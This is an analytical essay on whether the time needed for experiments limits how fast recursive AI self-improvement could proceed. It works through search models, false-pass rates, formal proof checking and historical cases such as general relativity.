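# Chains of hypotheses, the need for experiments, and the speed of an intelligence explosion

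## The argument and its premises

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so quickly that capability far outruns the earlier trend. Recursive self-improvement would drive it, with AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Some writers have expected this process to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, or even within a day. One argument against such speed is that even an AI system that thinks extremely fast cannot tell by thought alone which of its ideas are true, so it has to stop and run experiments, which take time.

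The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

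Good's passage gives no timetable, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines takeoff as the period between a system of roughly human ability and one whose intellect vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one "minutes, hours, or days". In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had put the length of takeoff at weeks or less. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a paper from the drug company Pfizer, quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky to specify the claims he disputes. The argument from experiments is mainly an argument against fast takeoff.

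No single text contains the whole argument, so the version below combines pieces that several authors wrote for different purposes. Some of those authors would not accept the conclusion.

1. An AI system improves itself by making discoveries.
2. Discoveries come in chains, and each link rests on the one before.
3. Without tests from outside, the number of candidate chains grows exponentially with the length of the chain.
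4. Tests take time and resources that faster thought does not reduce.
5. So self-improvement runs at the pace of experiments.

An experiment here means any test whose result cannot be worked out by thinking alone. It may be physical, like a laboratory assay, or digital, like a training run, which is the long computation that produces an AI model from data.

An invented example shows how the premises work together. Suppose a discovery requires a chain of ten hypotheses, with three rivals to choose from at each link. Someone who only thinks must choose among 3^10 = 59,049 complete chains, only one of which is right. Someone who tests the rivals at each link before moving on needs at most thirty tests, but has to wait for the results. That means up to thirty waits if the tests run one after another, or ten if the three rivals at each link are tested at the same time.

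### Where the premises come from

It is nearly agreed that AI would improve itself by discovery. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define recursive self-improvement as AI helping with its own research and development. They include among its products better architectures, training methods, chip designs and training data, as well as gains from specialisation among cooperating AI agents. But some routes to stronger AI need no discovery, such as running more copies. The researchers find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence, even if no single system outdid a person. An intelligence explosion of this kind would depend on the supply of chips, and premise 1 does not cover it.

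The evidence for chains of hypotheses is mostly historical. Luuk asks why Archimedes, who he thinks was about as intelligent as Gauss or Einstein, did not come up with relativity. He sets prehistoric knowledge at step 0 and relativity at step 1,000, then places Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could take hundreds of such steps in one lifetime. In a similar thought experiment, Genewein and colleagues argue that a modern model trained only on texts from before Newton would very probably not reason its way to general relativity.

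Both cases show that knowledge accumulates in order, but they are weaker evidence that the order depends on experiments. Archimedes lacked Brahe's planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley measurements of the speed of light, which he could not have obtained by thought alone. He also lacked algebraic notation and calculus, which are products of thought. A very fast thinker could in principle build the mathematical links of a chain without experiments, and Luuk accepts mathematics as an exception. The argument therefore holds only if a good share of the links are empirical.

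Luuk's text gives less support for the exponential growth in premise 3. He writes that most hypotheses will fail when a researcher explores "an exponentially large search space", but his example is the roughly 10³³ molecules that might make drugs. That is a very wide choice at one step, and it is little evidence about long chains. He discusses sequence separately, to explain why running many experiments in parallel cannot remove the wait. The assembled argument adds the link between the two points, which is that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

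The writer Ramez Naam made an earlier argument similar to premise 3, that designing minds may get harder much faster than minds get smarter. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence aimed at, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can reach only √2, or about 1.41, times the team's level, which is about 70% of its own. Each generation would be less intelligent than the one before, and the loop would die out. The writer Gwern quotes this in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and replies that difficulty this steep usually applies to finding exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a famously intractable problem, yet by 2007 programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Gwern adds that Naam holds computing resources fixed, although a capable agent could acquire more. The reply also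 applies to hypotheses. A researcher who guesses well never lists all 59,049 chains, so that number is an upper limit on the work, and the actual work may be far less.

Premise 4 has the most supporters. The technology writer Kevin Kelly named the opposing view in *Thinkism*, an essay on his site The Technium. Thinkism is the belief that one only has to think about a problem smartly enough to solve it. Kelly imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" would happen the next day. No intelligence, he writes, could work out how cells age by reading and contemplating the existing literature, or produce a working fusion reactor in a day from the records of past experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He thinks simulations help less than one might hope, because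 someone still has to check them against the real cell or atom, at the speed of the real process.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay against Bostrom, argues that AI research will not run on timescales of hours or days because other scientific and engineering projects do not. This inference is weaker than Kelly's, because the time human research takes includes reading, meetings, sleep and a great deal of slow thinking, all of which a fast AI would cut. The record of past projects does not show how much of the time was spent waiting for results.

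Kelly's examples are all physical. The closest statement about AI research comes from Genewein and colleagues, who write that even purely digital researchers working at superhuman speed must run larger and larger experiments and wait for the outcomes. They add that this applies less to digital experiments than to physical ones, but do not quantify the difference. They do not draw conclusion 5, and in the same report they judge that the growing difficulty of research is "perhaps only a minor friction" once huge numbers of artificial researchers can work on it.

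Luuk comes closest of the authors to the conclusion that discovery runs at the pace of experiments, but he draws it only for physical science. He expects a superintelligent system's competence to grow as an explosion in slow motion, over months and years, because in his model a test takes the same time however intelligent the tester is. He concedes that the whole process can be fast where testing is purely digital and fast. AI research, the case that matters most here, is largely digital, so it comes close to his exception.

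### Searching, waiting and paying for computation

Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish three limits: the number of hypotheses a researcher has to consider or test before finding the right one, the time from starting an experiment to having its result, and the computing power a test consumes.

The time an experiment takes, the computing power it uses and whether it finds anything useful can vary independently. A biologist who grows a cell culture for six weeks uses almost no computing power, and nobody can make the cells grow faster. An AI developer who trains a model on ten thousand chips for a week may be able to finish sooner with twenty thousand, but the extra chips would then be unavailable for other work. A thousand tiny trials might take an afternoon and use little computing power, and still find nothing because none of them tested a good idea.

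The remedies also differ. Better judgement reduces the amount of search needed but doesn't shorten any given test. Running ten tests in parallel instead of one after another saves time but not computation, and it works only if none of the tests depends on another's result. A smaller experiment that predicts the outcome of a larger one saves both. Genewein and colleagues are referring to computing power when they discuss larger and larger experiments, and to test time when they discuss waiting for outcomes. An AI developer could have plenty of computing power but too little time, or the reverse.

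Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. Genewein and colleagues think that a developer could probably scale up to about 20 times as many artificial researchers in hours, if it gave them priority over other computing work. They note that this covers only the thinking part of research, since artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data. If the extra researchers run on chips that would otherwise have run experiments, fewer experiments get done.

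### A slower explosion or none

Kelly ends by telling his readers that they can relax, because the Singularity, his word for the explosion, will always be near and never arrive. His evidence does not support this conclusion. He argues against instant discovery, but he expects a very capable AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and progress could be far from instant and still much faster than the earlier trend.

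Ord makes the distinction precise with what he calls generation time, the time from one AI system to the improved system it helped build. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can push this time arbitrarily close to zero, and he shows that as long as it stays above some minimum, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, as it does in some economic models. If each round adds a fixed amount of capability, growth eventually becomes linear. If each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth eventually becomes exponential, and possibly very steep. A system that doubled its efficiency every month would be about 4,000 times as efficient after a year.

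Suppose that ten rounds of improvement separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If testing makes each round take at least a month, the takeoff lasts ten months or more, which rules out Bostrom's fast takeoff and falls in the middle of his moderate range. If each round takes seven hours, all ten take less than three days. Premise 4 therefore affects how fast an explosion would be. Whether one happens at all depends on how much each round adds, and the relevant worry there is Naam's, that each further step in intelligence is harder than the last.

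Ord does mention the need for experiments elsewhere, among possible ceilings. He writes that even an optimal reasoner would not be omniscient and would have to experiment to gain knowledge. This concerns how far the process can go, and the process could still approach a distant ceiling quickly. A survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), makes a related distinction between systems that improve themselves recursively and systems that do so without bound, so evidence of recursive improvement is not yet evidence that the improvement is unbounded.

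### The quantities that matter

How strongly experiments slow an explosion depends on five quantities.

- The branching factor, b, is the number of rival hypotheses that look possible at each link of a chain. It was three in the example above.
- The chain length, d, is the number of links that must all be right before the discovery is made. Without any checks there are bᵈ candidate chains, so each extra link multiplies their number by b.
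- The false-pass rate, f, is the share of false hypotheses that an internal check fails to reject. An internal check is any way of rejecting a hypothesis without a new experiment, by proof, by simulation or by comparison with existing data. At f = 0 thought alone finds the right chain, and premise 3 has no force. At f = 1 thinking rejects nothing and the full bᵈ remain.
- Test time decides what each unavoidable experiment costs on the calendar. It can be seconds for a small program and years for a clinical trial.
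- The elasticity of substitution measures how far more thinking can make up for a lack of research compute, the computing power that a developer spends on experiments. The economic evidence on it is split: Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found in one model that thinking replaces computing power easily and in another that it hardly does so at all.

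## How the cost of search grows with the length of the chain

The exponential growth in premise 3 comes from the number of possible chains. Each of the b rival hypotheses at one link raises a further question with b possible answers of its own, so d links give bᵈ complete chains. With ten rivals at each link and six links, there are 10⁶, or one million, chains, and only one of them is right at every link.

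Suppose now that the researcher can run a decisive experiment at each link, one that always accepts the true hypothesis and always rejects a false one. Testing the ten hypotheses for the first link eliminates the 900,000 of the million chains that begin with a false hypothesis, without the researcher having to list them. Ten more tests settle the second link and eliminate another 90,000. All six links take at most 10 × 6 = 60 tests, or b × d in general. The average is about 33, because the researcher can stop testing at a link once the true hypothesis passes.

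The benefit of intermediate tests shrinks quickly as they get further apart. If the researcher can only test two links together, there are three blocks of 10² = 100 combinations each, which makes 300 tests. Testing three links together takes 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 tests, and a single test at the end of the chain brings the number back to a million. With d links, b options per link and m links tested together, the search takes (d/m) × bᵐ tests. This number grows exponentially with m, but for a given m, a longer chain only adds more blocks of the same size.

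### Clues along the way

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, proved a more general result about programs that search a branching tree of possibilities. Their algorithm uses clues, which are signs partway through that the search may be on the right track, such as a lemma that looks useful in a mathematical proof. If an ordinary search takes T steps, theirs takes on the order of q × T^(1/q) steps in the best case, where q is the number of points from which the search starts afresh. With T = 1,000,000 and q = 6, this formula gives 6 × 10 = 60, the same number as before.

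Real clues often mislead, but they can still greatly reduce the work of a search. In one example, a tree forks in two at every level and is a hundred levels deep, with one solution among its 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) endpoints. There are 1,000 clues halfway down. The solution lies below one of them, and the other 999 lead nowhere. A program that finds all the clues and then searches below each one visits about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ points, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁸. Although 99.9% of the clues are wrong, they cut the work by a factor of more than 500 billion.

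Orseau and colleagues also prove a lower limit. If there are *q* clues, each at most *a* levels below an earlier one, and the solution may lie anywhere within *a* levels of any clue, then every search algorithm needs at least (*q* + 1) × 2^(*a*−1) visits on average. This holds even if the algorithm knows in advance where all the clues are. The minimum number of visits therefore grows linearly with the number of false clues and exponentially with the distance between clues.

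The theorem solidly supports a restricted form of premise 3, that the amount of search needed to cross a stretch with no clues must grow exponentially with the length of the stretch. But the theorem doesn't require the clues to come from experiments. A lemma, for example, is a clue that comes from thought. The argument against a fast explosion therefore also needs the premise that thought supplies few useful clues about empirical questions.

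### What faster thinking buys

Suppose the researcher has no clues and has to check complete chains one by one. If each link has b possible hypotheses, there are bᵈ chains of length d, so a researcher who can check N chains can search every chain of length d as long as d is at most the base-b logarithm of N. Multiplying computing power by a million therefore adds six links at b = 10 and three at b = 100, however many links the researcher could handle before.

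| Rivals at each link (b) | Links added by 1,000 times more computing power | By a million times more | By a billion times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Some forecasts have the same logarithmic returns. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, describes a simulation of a chaotic system, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Each new value is the square of the last one minus 1.9. When the starting value was off by 10⁻¹⁰, a forecast stayed within 50% of the true value for 49 steps. A starting value a million times more accurate extended this to 74 steps. The paper also reports a test of Stockfish, a chess program, on 100 middle-game positions. Stockfish was just as likely to find the best move after examining 2²³ positions (about 8 million) as after 2³⁰ (about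 a billion).

The paper's conclusion that superintelligent machines may be barely better than people at predicting and planning goes too far. By its own estimate, a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of games. The chess test is also hard to interpret because the best move was determined by Stockfish itself with a longer search. A flat curve may mean only that Stockfish had already found most of what it would find by searching longer.

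A more basic problem is that the logarithm treats b, the number of hypotheses that look possible at each link, as fixed, when better judgement reduces it. With a budget of 10¹² chains, a mind facing ten hypotheses per link can handle 12 links. If better judgement cuts that number to about 3.2, the same budget covers 24 links. Reaching 24 links by speed alone would take a trillion times as much computing power.

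Computing power can also improve judgement, though. Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses neural networks to pick out promising moves, searches ahead from those, and then trains better networks on what the search found. It beat the chess engine Stockfish decisively in a thousand-game match. AlphaZero could improve this way without any contact with the outside world because the rules of chess determine who has won, but nobody has equivalent rules for how cells age.

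### A fallible check at every link

Most research falls somewhere between chess and blind guessing, because researchers can rule out many false hypotheses by thinking, but not all of them. A toy model, original to this reference, shows how reliably thinking has to rule out false hypotheses. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in real research.

At each link, the researcher applies an internal check to all b rival hypotheses. The check always passes the true hypothesis and passes each false one independently with probability f, the false-pass rate. A chain with any false link is false, but it remains a candidate as long as all its links pass.

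Let F(d) be the expected number of false chains still in play after d links. Some of them continue false chains that were already in play: each of the F(d − 1) earlier survivors has b possible continuations, all of them false, and a share f of these pass. The others branch off from the true chain, which has b − 1 false continuations at each link, of which a share f also pass. Adding the two gives

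F(d) = b·f·F(d − 1) + (b − 1)·f, with F(0) = 0.

With b = 10 and f = 0.2, the check catches four out of five false hypotheses, and the expected number of false chains after each of the first six links is 1.8, 5.4, 12.6, 27, 55.8 and about 113. If f is 0.05 instead, the expected numbers are 0.45, 0.68, 0.79, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.89, and they stay below one however long the chain gets.

| False-pass rate (f), with b = 10 | False chains left after 6 links | After 12 links | After 20 links |
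|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no check) | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10²⁰ |
| 0.2 | 113 | 7,371 | 1.9 million |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Which of these happens depends on b·f, the average number of false continuations of each false chain that survive the check. If b·f is above one, the number of false chains grows exponentially. If it is below one, each false line tends to die out and the total levels off. To keep b·f below one, the check has to reject more than 90% of false hypotheses at b = 10 and more than 99% at b = 100. A field where almost anything looks possible therefore needs a far stricter check than one where theory has already narrowed the options.

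The timing of the check matters as much as its strictness. At f = 0.05, checking every link leaves fewer than one false chain on average, whereas applying the same check only once to each complete six-link chain would leave about 50,000.

Even below the threshold, the researcher often needs an experiment to identify the true chain. With an average of 0.89 false chains remaining, the true chain is the only one left just 45% of the time or so. In the other cases, nothing the researcher has done so far can distinguish it from the remaining false chains, though there are usually only a few candidates left to test.

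Thinking can reduce f only so far. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2015), a reply to Bostrom, models an intelligent system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of data. Such a system can improve its accuracy until its calculations are perfect, and its speed up to the limit of its hardware. Beyond that it needs better data, which it can get only by interacting with the world. In the toy model, perfect calculation would remove every hypothesis that conflicts with the existing data, but it would not change the relative odds of two hypotheses that predict those data equally well.

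Benthall concludes from this that an intelligence explosion through changes to the system's own algorithms is not a serious worry. But a system might improve for a long time before reaching the limits he describes, because an exact update over a large set of hypotheses takes more calculation than any existing computer can do.

Premise 3 therefore needs amending. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with length, but the number a researcher has to deal with grows that way only under blind enumeration, or when the internal check is weaker than the threshold. Luuk's simulation of scientific discovery illustrates this, although he built it for another purpose. It contains 100 hypotheses that can matter and, in the harder settings, 900 that cannot. The 100 can be combined in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, but the simulated researcher tests each hypothesis at most once and gets a clear answer every time.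 No run therefore takes more than 1,000 tests, even when the researcher chooses what to test next almost entirely at random.

Genewein and colleagues list the growing effort of searching through hypotheses among the factors that could slow AI progress. In the same entry, they note that more capable systems may counteract this by coming up with better hypotheses and needing fewer experiments. In the toy model's terms, they expect b and f to fall as d rises. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, and the answer probably differs between fields because a check that works in one may be useless in another.

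### Confidence in a single chain

A researcher may also follow one line of reasoning without listing the rival hypotheses. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that twenty steps are all right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average, nine steps are right before the first mistake, and the work after it is wasted because later steps depend on earlier ones. For a 90% chance of getting all twenty steps right, the researcher would need to get each one right about 99.5% of the time.

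Good judgement can greatly reduce the number of chains a researcher must try, even without an experiment at every link. A researcher who is right 90% of the time at each of twenty links has a 12% chance of getting the whole chain right. If each new attempt errs independently, and the researcher can recognise the right answer at the end, success takes about eight attempts on average. At 50% per link, the average rises to about a million. With ten rivals at each link, blind enumeration would mean 10²⁰ chains. In effect, someone who is right with probability p at each link faces 1/p rivals there, or about 1.1 when p = 0.9.

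Repeating each step can make it more reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier language models went wrong after a few hundred moves at most. Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves and had several fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, vote on each one. An answer won once it was three votes ahead of any other. The system made every move correctly.

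If a single vote is wrong one time in a thousand, the wrong answer has about a one in a billion chance of getting three votes ahead first. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is then about 0.1%. The lead needed to keep that chance fixed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows as s × ln s. Compounding errors are therefore a much weaker obstacle than the 12% figure suggests, as long as the model is able to find the answer to each step.

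Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one on a single try. That was true in this experiment, because every copy received the winning strategy and the current position of the disks, and the correct move followed from those. At an empirical link in a chain of hypotheses, most copies may favour the wrong hypothesis because the published data favour it. If so, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

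### Where the model breaks down

The toy model assumes that the check's errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that this was not quite true even in their puzzle. With independent errors, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. The number was much higher when the program accepted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers, on the theory that a confused model tends to ramble, removed many of the shared errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

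In research, shared errors could do much more damage. A simulation might be perfect in 95% of projects and worthless in the other 5%, say because it leaves out a force that matters there. Its average false-pass rate is 0.05, well below the threshold at b = 10. But in one project out of twenty, all the false chains survive. With six links that is about a million chains, so the average is about 50,000, compared with 0.89 if the errors were independent. The researcher would usually have no sign of which kind of project it was. The average false-pass rate is therefore little use for predicting how many false chains survive, unless one also knows how strongly the errors are correlated.

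The true hypothesis may also be missing from the list. Nineteenth-century astronomers tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by searching for an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. The real explanation was Einstein's theory of gravity, which nobody could have listed before 1915. If the right answer is on the list 90% of the time at each link, it is on the list at all six links only 53% of the time.

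Adding hypotheses to the list until it must contain the truth does not work either. Luuk points out that the propositions one could entertain are effectively unlimited, and that nothing guides a search among those with no connection to existing theory or measurement. Genewein and colleagues discuss Lerchner's hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form new concepts. They call this the abstraction barrier. If it exists, such a system would tend to leave out the same true answers that people leave out, though the barrier would matter less for questions that existing concepts can express.

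If a strict check rejects every hypothesis on the list, the researcher at least knows that the list is incomplete or that the check has rejected the true hypothesis. The toy model assumes that the check never rejects a true hypothesis, but real checks sometimes do. With a 5% chance of this error at each link, the true chain survives six links only 74% of the time. A stricter check lowers f but usually raises this risk.

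Links may also depend on each other, which can help or hurt. It helps if the answer to one question narrows the next. If the first link has ten rivals but settling it leaves only five at each of the remaining five links, there are 10 × 5⁵ = 31,250 chains instead of a million. It hurts if nobody can judge a link on its own. Luuk's simulation has a setting for how strongly the hypotheses interact. When they interact weakly, the researcher can improve one at a time and reliably reach the best combination. When they interact strongly, whether a change helps depends on many other hypotheses, and exponentially many combinations fall short of the best even though no single change improves them. In the extreme case, research is like opening a combination lock, where a correct digit does nothing until all the others are correct too. Testing link by link then fails, and the search again grows exponentially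 with the length of the chain, even with perfect experiments.

The last assumption is that only one chain is right. That is reasonable for a question such as what causes a disease, but much less so for engineering, where many designs may work. If two of the ten options at each link lead to a working design, one chain in 5⁶ = 15,625 succeeds instead of one in a million. The growth is still exponential, but with a base of five rather than ten.

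The exponential growth can also disappear. *Flexible and Approximate Computation through State-Space Reduction* (Zhang, 2013) restates a theorem about finding the lowest-cost path to the bottom of a random tree in which some steps cost nothing. If each point has on average fewer than one zero-cost continuation, the expected amount of search grows exponentially with depth. If it has more than one, the search grows only linearly, because long zero-cost paths become common and the program can follow one down.

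The threshold resembles the one for b·f, but crossing it has the opposite effect. Having many surviving chains makes the search harder for a researcher who needs the one true explanation, since nearly all of them are false, but having many working chains makes it easy for an engineer, who will accept any of them. Zhang also shows how to move a hard problem across the threshold by treating small costs as zero. The expected running time then grows at most as the cube of the depth, but the answer is somewhat worse than the best possible. On travelling-salesman problems with 100 to 1,000 cities, this method was faster than a standard alternative and found shorter tours.

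Much of AI research is engineering in this sense. A developer who wants a more efficient training method does not need to find the best one, or even to understand correctly why the method works. Premise 3 is therefore weaker for finding improvements to AI systems than for finding out how cells age, though a developer still has to establish that an improvement is real.

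## What can be ruled out without an experiment

An improvement can sometimes be shown to be real without an experiment. The toy model's internal checks (proof, existing data and simulation) differ greatly in the resources they require and in how many false hypotheses they fail to reject.

### Proof

The clearest cases of long chains searched without any physical experiment come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the finished proof to 16 November, about six weeks later. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according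 to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. When Alpöge tried to turn the argument into readable prose, it soon passed 250,000 pages, too long for anyone to referee in the usual way. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the result within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

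In a proof this long, even very rare errors would matter. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) describes running a second, separately written kernel over the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance that all of them were sound would be only about 23%. The kernel found no errors, and the false-pass rate of a check this strict is far below the threshold for any plausible number of rivals per link.

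The false-pass rate is still not exactly zero. The security firm Trail of Bits found a fault in Lean that let it "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). When a program cut a one-character piece out of a text at an absurdly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire text. Together these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The fault was outside the kernel, and a proof could exploit it only by using a feature that trusts compiled code. Lean lists any use of that feature as an extra axiom. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not depend on this feature.

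If somebody mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists had already written and vetted the formal statement, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. For a new result, a person still has to check whether the formal statement captures the intended claim.

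The kernel narrows the search less than its reliability suggests, because many wrong turns in mathematics are true statements that don't help prove the theorem, and the kernel accepts their proofs. In September 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. They wasted so few partly because mathematicians had already found the route in the 1990s.

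Nobody had such a route for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls it an important stepping stone. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) gives Alpöge's account at length. He had the idea of combining two very different methods that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the real situation that resembled it. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. He had prepared for this problem since his student days, so the choice of direction was partly human. With that help, an AI system got through an extremely long argument in weeks. This is strong evidence against the idea that thinking fails on a chain of hypotheses just because the chain is long.

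Proofs can also be cheap. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on problems that had all stalled for at least a decade, and it put their total computing cost at about $2,000 (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026).

This reliability does not carry over to hypotheses about the world, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, which may be false. For example, the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann also worked out, is as consistent as Euclid's flat geometry, so Lean would accept correct theorems about either. Only observation can determine which of them describes the space around the Sun. In the toy model, a proof checker used to choose between rival theories of nature therefore has a false-pass rate close to one, because it passes every consistent theory.

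Researchers can use logic to reject a theory that contradicts itself or something already established. An engineer can dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without building it, because it would violate the conservation of energy. But confidence in that law comes from a long record of experiments, so the engineer's argument still depends on them.

### Getting more out of existing data

People have long disputed how much an extremely intelligent mind could learn from a small amount of data. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, for a total of 4,194,304 bits after about a month and a half. Over the following decades, with only a few more such messages, physicists work out much of the physics of the universe the messages come from.

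Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, and would be directly considering it, though perhaps not as the leading hypothesis.

Some arithmetic supports him. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty well-chosen bits could in principle single out one chain among a million. One uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits, so the quantity of data does not limit the inference.

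This is limited because most of those bits have no bearing on the question. Yudkowsky himself notes the exception that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. If two theories predict the same images, seeing a thousand more images doesn't change the odds between them.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal builds a reply on this point. The first few frames would indeed teach such a mind a great deal, perhaps that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. But after twenty frames of steady acceleration, the next one adds almost nothing. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, and the video doesn't reveal this. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds that would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes an apple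 several billion times harder. (The acceleration in titotal's own calculation is ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.)

In the video, two apples fall side by side and do not visibly approach each other. titotal notes that this would look like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity to someone who knew nothing about the Earth's size or mass. A constant force from the ground, or a camera in an accelerating spaceship, would be a simpler explanation. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

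Einstein's starting point for general relativity was that steady acceleration, as in the spaceship, feels the same as gravity. A powerful mind might well get from the video of the apple to that idea, as Yudkowsky supposes. But because of the same equivalence, it could not learn from the video whether the idea was true.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less here than they seem to. Yudkowsky's sentence is about getting the true theory onto the list of candidates, while titotal interprets it as a claim that the system would give that theory a fairly high probability. The webcam story addresses the worry that the true hypothesis may be missing from the list, but it doesn't lower the false-pass rate. titotal demonstrates that remaining problem by showing pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealing that both came from computer animations whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor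 Einstein's.

#### Was Einstein's theory established before the eclipse?

The history of general relativity is a better case for relying on old data. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody needed to wait for this result. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory got the rate wrong by about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein's theory gave the right rate. Scientists hesitated to count this as a success because the measurements were older than the theory, and the page calls that rule a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and to cheating.

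The history before 1919 supports this more than the website mentions. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds, which was wrong. The finished theory of 1915 gave 43, with no adjustable numbers. Existing data was enough to reject the false version and support the better one, without a new experiment.

The website's figure of eight years between theory and test is right only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein first published a prediction for the bending of light. That prediction was half the right size, so a successful eclipse expedition in 1912 would have contradicted it, and a physicist who had accepted the idea in 1911 because it was elegant would have been wrong. About three and a half years passed between the finished theory and its test.

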